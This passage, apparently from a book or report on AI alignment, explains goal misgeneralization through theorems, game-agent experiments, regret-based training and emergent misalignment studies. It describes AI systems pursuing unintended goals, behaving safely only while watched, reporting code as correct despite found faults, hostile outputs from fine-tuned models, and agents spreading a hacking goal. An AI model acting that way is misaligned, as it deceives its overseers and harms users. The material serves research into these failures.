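These are only a little worse than −0.4 and −0.8. The calculation does not require the two measures to stay related after the second drug arrives, but someone has to know that they were related in training. Raising the figure from 90 to 100 percent would improve the first limit only to −0.6, because the AI might also count some patients with bad blood test results as healthy.

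Two goals can differ more than this and still lead to the same behavior in training. In the capacity model, a firm that only wanted to keep its machines running would act exactly like a profit maximizer at any price above 6. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers such cases. Let S be the set of conditions used in training, U the goal that training rewards, and Ũ some other goal. The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between U and Ũ if, in every condition in S, exactly the same policies are best for both.

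One example is an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training code, and every label is right. An AI that aims to give the correct label will do exactly as well in training as one that aims to give the label the engineer would give. The two behave differently only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second AI would call this code correct even if it had found the faults.

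Friedl and colleagues call two goals *substantially divergent* if, in some conditions, every policy that is best for one does very badly by the other. They consider training that could return any agent that does as well as possible in the training conditions, in an environment that is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one. They prove that such training may return an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal outside the training conditions. This is *goal misgeneralization*, which researchers have also observed in game-playing agents. More training in the same conditions would not help, because an agent pursuing either goal would keep earning full reward.

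Flawed rewards can make the problem worse. Suppose the engineer mislabels 2 percent of the training code, always by overlooking the same kind of fault. An AI that gives the correct label earns reward on 98 percent of cases, while one that predicts the engineer's label earns it on all of them. With accurate labels, both would earn the same reward, but these errors make training favor the wrong goal.

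When the rewards are correct, the proof shows only that the wrong goal is possible. It assumes that training favors none of the agents that do equally well over the others, and training probably does favor some. The 50 image networks, for example, scored within a few points of one another on pixelated photographs, although networks with the same score on ordinary photographs could in principle have done almost anything with pixelated ones. Whatever makes a learning process favor some of these solutions over others is called its *inductive bias*. This bias could favor giving the correct label, perhaps because that is simpler to learn, or predicting the engineer, and a perfect score in training is compatible with both.

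## When competence carries over, and whether goals do too

Systems with different beliefs about the world and different goals can all score perfectly in one set of conditions. Developers can narrow the possibilities by testing a system in more varied conditions, and the learning process may favor some solutions even without such tests. Varied testing reveals a lot about a system's beliefs but much less about its goals, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems will keep the intended goals as they become more capable.

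### What success in varied conditions requires

A baker who always adds 25 percent to cost earns as much as one who maximizes profit, as long as only costs change. If rival shops also open and close, no fixed markup will always earn as much, and the baker needs a way to work out how customers will respond. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved more generally that any agent doing well after a wide enough range of changes must have learned how its environment works.

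They describe the environment with a causal model, which lists the variables, records which ones directly affect which others, and gives the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. The changes it faces are *local interventions*, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as setting every patient's blood pressure to the same level. A change can also be a mixture, with one intervention happening with some probability and another happening otherwise. The theorem has three main assumptions:

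- The agent knows which change has occurred and does well after every local intervention and every mixture of them.
- Its decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its utility. A diagnosis meets this condition, since it doesn't alter the disease, but a move in chess does not.
- No single decision is best in every possible environment.

If the agent's decisions are optimal, someone who knows its utility function and sees what it decides after each change can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average, require coincidences so exact that they have zero probability in a randomly chosen environment.

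The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the driving program must decide whether to slow down before it knows if there is ice on the road. Slowing down has a utility of 0.8 in any conditions. Keeping its speed has a utility of 1 on a dry road and 0 on ice, so the program should slow down when the chance of ice is above 20 percent. An observer tells the program that there will be fog with probability q, and that otherwise the road will certainly be dry. If fog brings ice with probability p, the chance of ice is q × p. Suppose the program keeps its speed when q is below 0.5 and slows down when it is above. At the switching point the two options must be equally good, so

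0.5 × p = 0.2

and p is 0.4. To learn about clear weather, the observer mixes it with a road that is certain to be icy. If the program now switches when the probability of clear weather is about 0.89, the chance of ice in clear weather must be 0.1. Imposing fog therefore raises the chance of ice from 10 to 40 percent, which means that fog causes ice. The observer has learned this only from when the program slows down.

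Real agents make mistakes, but Richens and Everitt show that small mistakes make the reconstruction only slightly less precise. If the program's choices can fall short of the best expected utility by up to 0.02, the observer can infer from a switch at q = 0.5 that p is between 0.36 and 0.44. The observer could still tell that fog causes ice, but might miss a much weaker cause.

This result complements Bellot and colleagues' medical example, in which two world models fit the training record but favored different treatments. If the AI also had to choose well after every change to patients' blood pressure, a wrong model would eventually lead it to the wrong treatment. Richens and Everitt make a similar point about a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. To do well there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases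 and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem lets us infer knowledge from performance, but it doesn't show that varied training will produce that performance. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. For example, records of which patients have a disease and which have a symptom generally don't show which causes the other. Developers also can't test a system after every possible change. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete model, so the observer's confidence should still depend on which changes the tests included.

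### Agents that can pursue many goals

A later theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that takes instructions, such as a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Each instruction is a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, that it can get from any situation to any other, and that the rules of the environment don't change.

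Suppose the robot's tool grips a worn bolt with a fixed probability. The observer asks the robot either to turn left and then grip the bolt at most k times in ten tries, or to turn right and then grip it more than k times. The robot has to make all ten tries either way, so its only real decision is which result to bet on.

If the tool grips 30 percent of the time, the chance of more than two grips in ten tries is 62 percent, so a robot that chooses well turns right when k is 2. When k is 3, it turns left, because the chance of at most three grips is 65 percent. An observer who didn't know how often the tool grips could infer from this switch that the rate is between about 26 and 36 percent. With 100 tries, a switch at k = 30 would narrow the range to about one percentage point.

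The theorem turns this procedure into a general bound. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to some result and P̂ the probability that the observer works out from the agent's choices. Let n be the largest number of steps in the agent's instructions, and let δ measure how far it falls short, so that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

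For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The limit is about the same for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, but on instructions with 1,001 steps. Long tasks require accurate knowledge because small errors add up over many steps.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an event with probability P = 0.01, and the same n and δ as in the first case, the error can be as large as 0.015, so the agent might have learned nothing about the event. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. To do as well as possible, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities.

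They tested the method in a small artificial environment with 20 situations and five possible actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The probabilities the method recovered were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer tasks.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for agents that do well only on average, act partly at random, or can't observe everything relevant. Suppose an agent must choose between two bets, and the better one wins 75 percent of the time. If the agent wins at least 95 percent as often as one that always chooses the better bet, it can choose the worse bet at most 7.5 percent of the time, so it must be able to tell the two apart. If the better bet wins only 51 percent of the time, an agent could meet the same standard while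 always choosing the worse one. Under further assumptions, any two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests must draw the same distinctions. But Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test, which is close to Winter's objection.

### Why a world model does not determine a goal

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning means working out what an agent should do from its goal and world model. Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer the agent's goal from its behavior and world model. Their theorem covers the third case, recovering the world model from the behavior and the goal. An observer therefore has to know what the driving program or the robot is trying to do before working out what it knows from its choices.

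The 2024 theorem has the same requirement. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse result, that a complete causal model of an environment is enough to find the best decision after any change, for any utility function that depends on the environment's variables. A medical AI could therefore use the same model to choose the treatment most likely to cure a patient, the one most likely to produce a good blood test, or the one most likely to cause harm.

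Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A drone with a harmless goal can still be dangerous, since it will set the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The theorems give some reason to expect that drones with long records of success in varied conditions will have accurate maps, but no reason to expect one cargo over the other. Levine also describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents picked up from another AI agent the goal of hacking the site, though no human had supplied that goal.

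Varied training can still rule out some unintended goals. A driving program trained on clear days might have learned to pursue either passenger safety or smooth braking, and training it in emergencies that require hard braking will distinguish the two. This works only when the goals require different actions in some training condition. For example, if an engineer labels code and is always right, training on more varied code would not distinguish an AI that aims to give correct labels from one that aims to predict the engineer's labels.

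### What learning favors when several answers fit

When several goals or beliefs fit everything that happened in training, which one a system acquires depends on its inductive bias. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that no method can learn anything about new cases without such a bias. In their example, an unknown rule assigns a number from 0 to 18 to each of those same numbers. It assigns 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it also assigns 0 to 0. But another rule, which also fits, is

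x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

counted in a circle so that 19 becomes 0. It assigns 9 to 0. In all, 19¹⁶ rules fit the three observations, and exactly one in 19 of them gives each possible answer for 0.

They then turn the example into a model of natural selection, in which every possible rule starts out equally common in a population. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives if its rule, given that number, gives that same number back. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have rules that are right for those numbers. If the fourth day brings a new number, only one survivor in 19 will get it right, just as if no selection had happened. Selection would have prepared the creatures for the fourth day only if simple rules had been more common to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was true of early life, because natural processes assemble simple molecular machinery more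 often than complicated machinery.

Learners cannot discover from experience alone which bias works, because the same counting argument applies to a series of problems. Every possible next problem appears in equally many of the continuations that fit the earlier ones. Past success with simple rules therefore supports their future success only for someone already biased toward expecting such patterns to continue.

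Ebtekar and colleagues favor a version of *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the data, halving the weight for each additional bit of length. A program 20 bits longer than another therefore starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. No computer can carry out this procedure exactly, so it serves as a standard for comparing practical methods.

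A program's length depends on the programming language. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Define "grue" as green until 2020 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" as blue until 2020 and green afterwards. In English, "emeralds are green" is a simpler hypothesis than "emeralds are grue". In a language whose only color words are "grue" and "bleen", "emeralds are grue" is simpler, because the speaker has to define green as grue until 2020 and bleen afterwards.

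Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring length relative to everything a learner can already look up or use. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy needs only the words "text of Hamlet" to find it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival method can predict substantially better than this version of Solomonoff induction only if the rival's code already contains information about the data to come. No method available to the learner is therefore likely to do much better, though the predictions may still be wrong. Critics dispute whether Solomonoff induction deserves its status as the ideal, but Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that researchers regularly use it to try to explain modern neural networks.

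Some evidence suggests that neural networks have a similar bias. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that, among large networks with random settings that fit the training data, a disproportionate number compute something a much smaller network could also compute. Nobody has shown that this bias extends to all short programs, or how it affects the methods companies use to train their systems.

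The argument leads to a version of Goodman's puzzle for AI safety. Let E be anything that was true throughout training and stops being true when people start using the system. Ebtekar and colleagues define *saferous* as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise". Every safe response in training is also saferous, so the training record fits a system that will become dangerous just as well as one that will stay safe. They point out that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules, can be understood as introducing such a condition.

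A bias toward simplicity makes "safe" more likely than "saferous" if E is hard to describe. If defining E takes 20 extra bits, "saferous" starts out about a million times less likely, and training on safe examples doesn't change those odds because both fit the examples equally well. But if the system already has a concept that will serve as E, such as "someone is checking the answers", the definition might take only 3 extra bits, and the odds would be 8 to 1 in favor of "safe". These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure such lengths inside a trained network. Still, one can't dismiss every unintended goal as contrived, because a system that knows a lot about its own situation can define many possible conditions with few extra bits.

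Errors in training can also overcome a preference for the simpler goal. For example, an AI might learn to judge computer code from an engineer who mislabels 2 percent of cases. If giving correct answers starts with a million-to-one advantage over predicting the engineer, four wrong labels are enough to reverse it. The hypothesis that the labels are correct 98 percent of the time gives each wrong label a probability of 1 in 50, while the hypothesis that exactly predicts the engineer gives it a probability near 1. Four wrong labels therefore shift the odds by a factor of more than 6 million.

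To tell whether a better learning method would help, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest asking what an ideal learner would do with the same data and background knowledge. For example, some image classifiers distinguish water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If the ideal learner would avoid this mistake, the method is at fault. Otherwise, the developers need to supply more information. They would also need to do so if the ideal learner couldn't tell "safe" from "saferous".

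### Whether capabilities outlast intended goals

An AI system is *aligned* to the extent that it pursues what its developers intended. In 2022, Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that AI capabilities will at some point begin to work well far beyond training, and that alignment will predictably not carry over. This is the "sharp left turn" that Pope disputes.

His argument depends on the claim that experience gives a system reason to correct its false beliefs but not its unintended goals. If the driving program wrongly believes that it can brake quickly on ice, it will skid, which gives it a reason to correct the belief whether its goal is to protect its passengers or to cover as many kilometers as possible. But no amount of experience with ice will show a program whose only goal is distance that it ought to care about passengers. In a follow-up post, Soares compares capability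 to a well that systems slide into from different starting points, ending up in much the same place.

The world-model theorems support this half of his argument. Two agents whose different utility functions depend on the same variables must have learned the same causal model if they both do well after every change. The theorems don't imply that two agents with the same knowledge will converge on the same goal.

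Beren Millidge takes the opposite view, that values are easier to learn than capabilities and carry over further. Judging a result is often easier than producing it. Someone who can't cook can still recognize a good meal. A system might therefore learn what people want well before it can provide it, especially if it learns from human writing, which is full of judgments about how people should behave. Some goals also apply in many areas. Skill in chemistry is of little use in plumbing, but a system that tries to follow its users' instructions can pursue that goal in both. As its knowledge grows, it should also get better at working out what the instructions mean.

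Both arguments are incomplete. Millidge's argument makes it likely that a capable system will understand human values, but that understanding is part of its world model, which can serve any goal. For example, an AI that predicts the engineer's labels needs to understand the engineer very well. Soares's argument explains why an unintended goal would persist, but the same reasoning implies that an intended goal would persist too, since a lack of pressure toward good goals doesn't imply pressure away from them. To conclude that alignment will predictably fail, Soares must also claim that training usually instills a goal that only resembles the intended one.

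Much of the disagreement is therefore about what training produces. Millidge's optimism about new situations is reasonable if a system is firmly motivated to be helpful. But if it is motivated to do something that merely coincided with being helpful in training, greater capability gives it more situations in which pursuing that goal isn't helpful. Simplicity favors the intended goal in some cases and a rival in others, so we can't tell from general arguments about inductive bias which kind of motivation is more common.

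Developers are part of the world a system learns from, and they correct its goals when they notice bad behavior, so the amount of supervision matters too. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, tries to reconcile the two sides partly by pointing to their different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI systems and how independently the systems will act. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Supervision works best if capabilities grow gradually, because people then have time to find failures and retrain the system. Soares expects a sharper change, by analogy with humans, whose abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues instead that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. But even gradual growth would eventually take systems into work their supervisors can't judge well.

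Good behavior under conditions like those of training fits both views, so it can't help decide between them. A useful test needs a new situation in which the intended goal and a plausible rival call for different actions. The system must be able to achieve either goal, and it should have no reason to think people are checking. Soares's view would gain support if systems in such tests often pursued the rival goal skillfully, and if such cases made up a growing share of failures as systems became more capable. It would also gain support if copies trained from different random seeds agreed about the facts but pursued different goals.

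Millidge's view would gain support if systems usually pursued the intended goal and most of their failures were unskilled attempts at that goal. The strongest evidence would come from tasks that a system has only just become able to attempt, since his view implies that systems should have good intentions before they have the skill to act on them well.

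## What trained game-playing agents do in unfamiliar environments

In a video game, researchers can control everything an agent encounters in training, then change one thing so that the intended goal and a rival goal require different actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had required the same actions in every training level, so the rewards could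 not favor one goal over the other.

Counting collected coins can hide this failure, because the coin is often in the path of an agent that heads right. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1 percent of levels, but a program that only moves and jumps to the right collected it in 55.5 percent. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

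The agent might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. But the part of its network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no noticeable difference, so one training process had produced two unintended goals in the same agent, moving right and reaching the wall.

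An agent that goes to the wrong place on purpose is hard to tell from one that is lost. Langosco and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal or if it is following a fixed program. In a small maze, their test gave a 99.99 percent probability that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, but only 7 percent for the path of an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The test uses only behavior, so it can show only that an agent acts as if it has a goal, but it compares the maximizer description with an alternative.

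More varied training helped. Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another team, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. Agents needed more variety in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese near the upper right corner. They kept relying on the cheese's location until it could appear across quite a large area in training.

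### One score for each object

CoinRun tests one intended goal against one obvious alternative. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict more generally what an agent will pursue, given its training history. Their agents received a reward for reaching an object in a small maze, such as a red cross, and a small penalty for each step that didn't reach it. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 objects, which came in three colors and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, for a total of 108 agents. Training for another 190 agents included a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

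They then put every agent in mazes with two of 24 objects, 100 times for each of the 276 possible pairs. Some of these objects had a color or shape that no agent had been rewarded for reaching. Nothing in training required an agent's choices to be consistent. An agent could have preferred a blue ring to a green cross, the green cross to a black diamond, and the black diamond to the blue ring.

To measure consistency, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system, which rates chess players. Each agent has its own score V for every object, and the probability that it reaches A rather than B is

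1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A scores 200 points more than B, the agent should choose A 76 percent of the time. If B also scores 200 more than C, then A is 400 ahead of C, and the agent should choose A over C 91 percent of the time. Researchers can therefore use the scores to predict choices between pairs that weren't used to fit them. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. Across all 298 agents, and leaving out near-ties, 89.73 percent of their predictions about which object the agent chose more often were correct.

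Within these mazes, each agent was close to an as-if maximizer, with some randomness in its choices. This doesn't show that the agents contain anything like a list of goals, because their choices would also be consistent if each color and shape exerted a steady pull on their movements. The agents also did not pursue most of the objects, so many of these preferences are between two things that an agent usually passed by.

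### Predicting preferences from training history

Shape usually influenced the agents more than color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things to diamonds, apparently because diamonds are less noticeable to these networks. Black, the color of the maze walls, had the least influence of all.

Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier maze experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time. The two experiments used different networks and different images, so neither supports a general rule about color and shape.

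Earlier training also affected what agents sought later. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds, even though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and kept a preference for the new one from developing. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

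Brown and Young's method for predicting such effects, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the network with ten numbers that change over a simulated course of training. An object's value is the sum of the values of its color and its shape. Training on a goal raises the goal's value toward a target, and other features gain or lose according to how similar they are to the goal. If a stage of training runs to completion, the value of feature i changes by

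(1.43 − v) × s(i, g) / s(g, g)

Here v is the goal's value when the stage begins, s(i, g) is the similarity between the feature and the goal, and s(g, g) is the goal's similarity to itself. The target of 1.43 and the similarities come from fitting the model to the agents' behavior. A feature's similarity to itself measures how readily agents learn to pursue it: 8.88 for cross, 4.52 for red and 3.50 for diamond. The similarity between red and cross is −0.41.

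For a red cross, s(g, g) is 8.88 + 4.52 − 2 × 0.41, or about 12.57. The cross shape accounts for 8.88 − 0.41 = 8.47 of this. If all values start at zero, training therefore gives the cross shape a value of 1.43 × 8.47 / 12.57 = 0.97 and red a value of 0.47. The table shows the same calculation for other training histories.

| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
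| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

An agent trained on the red diamond already values a red cross at 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 before it has received any reward from one. The second stage therefore has less to correct, and the value of the cross shape ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97. If the red cross comes first, the cross shape keeps most of its value. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The effect also fits Nelson and Winter's account of selection. For an agent whose new goal is a red cross, heading for red things is close to an eligible rule, so there is little pressure to replace it during training. Some agents' rewards did not fall when the goal changed, because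 the agents were already pursuing one of the new goal's features.

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error by how far its predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices, counting "reached neither object" as a third outcome:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Treating all three outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Using only the last training stage | 0.204 |
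| Using all stages but ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Best possible with one score per object, fitted to each agent separately | 0.092 |

In 87.71 percent of cases, the full model picked the object that the agent reached more often, compared with 77.28 percent for the version that used only the last stage. Leaving out the attempts in which an agent reached neither object lowers the full model's figure to 79.03 percent, which is probably the fairer number to compare with the 89.73 percent for the scores. Knowing an agent's earlier training clearly helps. The order of the stages adds little on average, but it matters a great deal for some pairs of goals.

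The model also did nearly as well on agents left out of the fitting. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, still about half the error from guessing.

These agents' choices followed a consistent ranking, but the ranking could not be worked out from the reward. An agent earns the same reward for reaching a red cross whether it would otherwise prefer a blue cross or a red ring. Winter's objection therefore applies here much more to what the agents maximize than to whether they can be described as maximizing something.

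Brown and Young could predict the rankings only because they had watched similar agents in the test mazes. Their method is like forecasting how one firm will behave in a slump from how other firms behaved in the same slump. Such predictions are useful when developers can test many small systems before building a large one, provided the large one learns in the same way.

Nobody knows whether these results would hold beyond the experiments, which used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each training history. Only the objects changed, and the mazes stayed familiar, so the agents could be expected to find their way. Adding up the values of a color and a shape suits objects that researchers built out of colors and shapes, but a goal such as honesty may not break into parts like this.

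### Why a simpler goal can last

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, looked at how an agent's goal changes during training. In their game, a mouse crosses an open grid to reach some cheese. When the cheese was always in the top left corner during training, the mouse learned to go to the corner and kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. In other runs, the cheese was in a random place in 60 percent of training episodes. The mouse still began by moving up and left at random. It then typically learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and only later went straight for the cheese. The mouse kept to each strategy for a long time, then switched quite suddenly to the next.

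They explain this as a trade-off between simplicity and *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. For an idealized learner that has seen n episodes, they prove that the strategy with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ × ln n

is favored when n is large. λ measures the strategy's complexity by how precisely the network's parameters must be set to produce it. Because n grows much faster than ln n, regret eventually matters more. The learner switches from a simple strategy to a better but more complex one when n / ln n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

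Elliott and colleagues estimated the complexity at about 126 for the corner strategy and 329 for going straight to the cheese. If going to the corner lost the agent 0.05 of reward per episode, it would switch to the cheese strategy after about 43,000 episodes. If the cheese were away from the corner only a tenth as often, the loss would fall to 0.005 and the switch would take about 527,000 episodes. An agent whose training ended before the switch would keep the wrong goal, even though its training had included evidence against that goal.

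These regret figures are only illustrative, and the proof does not cover the algorithm that trained the mouse. But in the experiment, regret fell and estimated complexity rose at each switch, as predicted.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If revealing levels are rare, developers can train on them more often, but they first have to find them without knowing which wrong goal the agent will learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to find these levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is somewhere else, so searching for high-regret levels will find the ones that expose the mistake.

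Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of levels. A mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training always stops a little short of the maximum average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if the allowed shortfall is at least as large as the share of levels where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior.

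*Minimax regret* training instead uses an adversary, a program that chooses levels to make the agent's regret as high as possible. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle have no regret on any level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If such an agent gets within 0.01 of that minimum, its reward will be within 0.01 of the best possible on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen, because no mixture can produce more regret than the worst one. In effect, the selecting environment now includes every level the adversary can choose, however rare it was originally.

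The adversary has to choose levels with high regret, not just low reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized reward, usually about 80 percent of the levels it collected were mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese, and agents trained this way did badly everywhere.

In practice, the adversary keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It regularly samples new ones from the ordinary mixture, estimates the agent's regret on them, and keeps those with the highest estimates for training. A more advanced version also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones, such as moving a wall.

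Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods in three kinds of maze. Where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of levels, while all the regret methods worked at 1 percent. Where the cheese usually sat on a dish, ordinary training worked only if the cheese and dish were apart in about 1 percent of levels. When such levels were rarer, training for more than seven times as long helped only slightly, and most of the regret methods still did better in the original time. The best combination, which used the more advanced adversary and an exact calculation of regret, worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, the smallest nonzero share they tried.

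That exact calculation requires knowing the best possible reward in every level, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. The usual substitute is the best reward the agent has earned on that level. This failed in the third maze, where the agent earns rewards by opening chests and needs a key for each. Most training levels had few keys and many chests, which led agents to collect keys for their own sake. The levels that would have exposed this problem had many keys and few chests, so an agent rarely did well on them by chance. Its best reward therefore stayed low, as did its estimated regret, and the advanced adversary passed over those levels. With this estimate, training with the adversary produced worse results than ordinary training. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also found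 that existing estimates miss challenging levels. They propose one that does better, especially in larger environments.

An adversary can only use levels it can reach, so when the ordinary mixture contained no revealing levels, the methods worked only if the adversary's changes could create some, for instance by moving the cheese. Even agents that did well overall sometimes failed to go for the cheese in certain places in the maze.

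The guarantee also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels, where developers are least likely to have checked it. If the reward came from the engineer who overlooks subtle faults in code, an AI that correctly reported one would appear to have high regret. The adversary would then pick more code with such faults, and training would push the AI toward the wrong goal faster than if these cases had stayed rare.

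## What language models do outside their training conditions

Researchers who study a maze agent know which goal they rewarded, and they can move that goal to see whether the agent follows it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents, learn from far more varied material. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, which is called *pretraining*. They then use examples of good answers and reinforcement learning to train it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples.

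When a language model misbehaves in a new situation, its errors may vary from one attempt to the next. It may make the same mistake every time without pursuing a goal, as an image network can with pixelated photographs. Or it may be pursuing an unintended goal, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

### Flawed code and hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The journal *Nature* published the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press notice about the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. For example, when asked for philosophical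 thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

The coding examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly". Context affected how far the bad behavior spread. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and colleagues found no broad effect when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. One explanation is that a model learns from the examples what the answerer intends, and someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program probably means harm in other ways too.

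The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on the 48 questions Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 models with publicly available parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on secure code and on insecure code, with two random seeds, and had it complete 240 sentences three times each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model, wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun.

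Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and Schreiber and Goldstein measured the gap between the secure and insecure versions to control for any general damage from fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.1 had gaps of 3.1 and 4.4 points with the two seeds, and Qwen3-235B had gaps of 1.0 and 1.2. These were the only models with statistically significant gaps with both seeds, although three others had one with a single seed. Larger models tended to have larger gaps, and both models with consistent gaps had more than 200 billion parameters, so the rarity of the effect in small models is weak evidence that it is rare in large ones.

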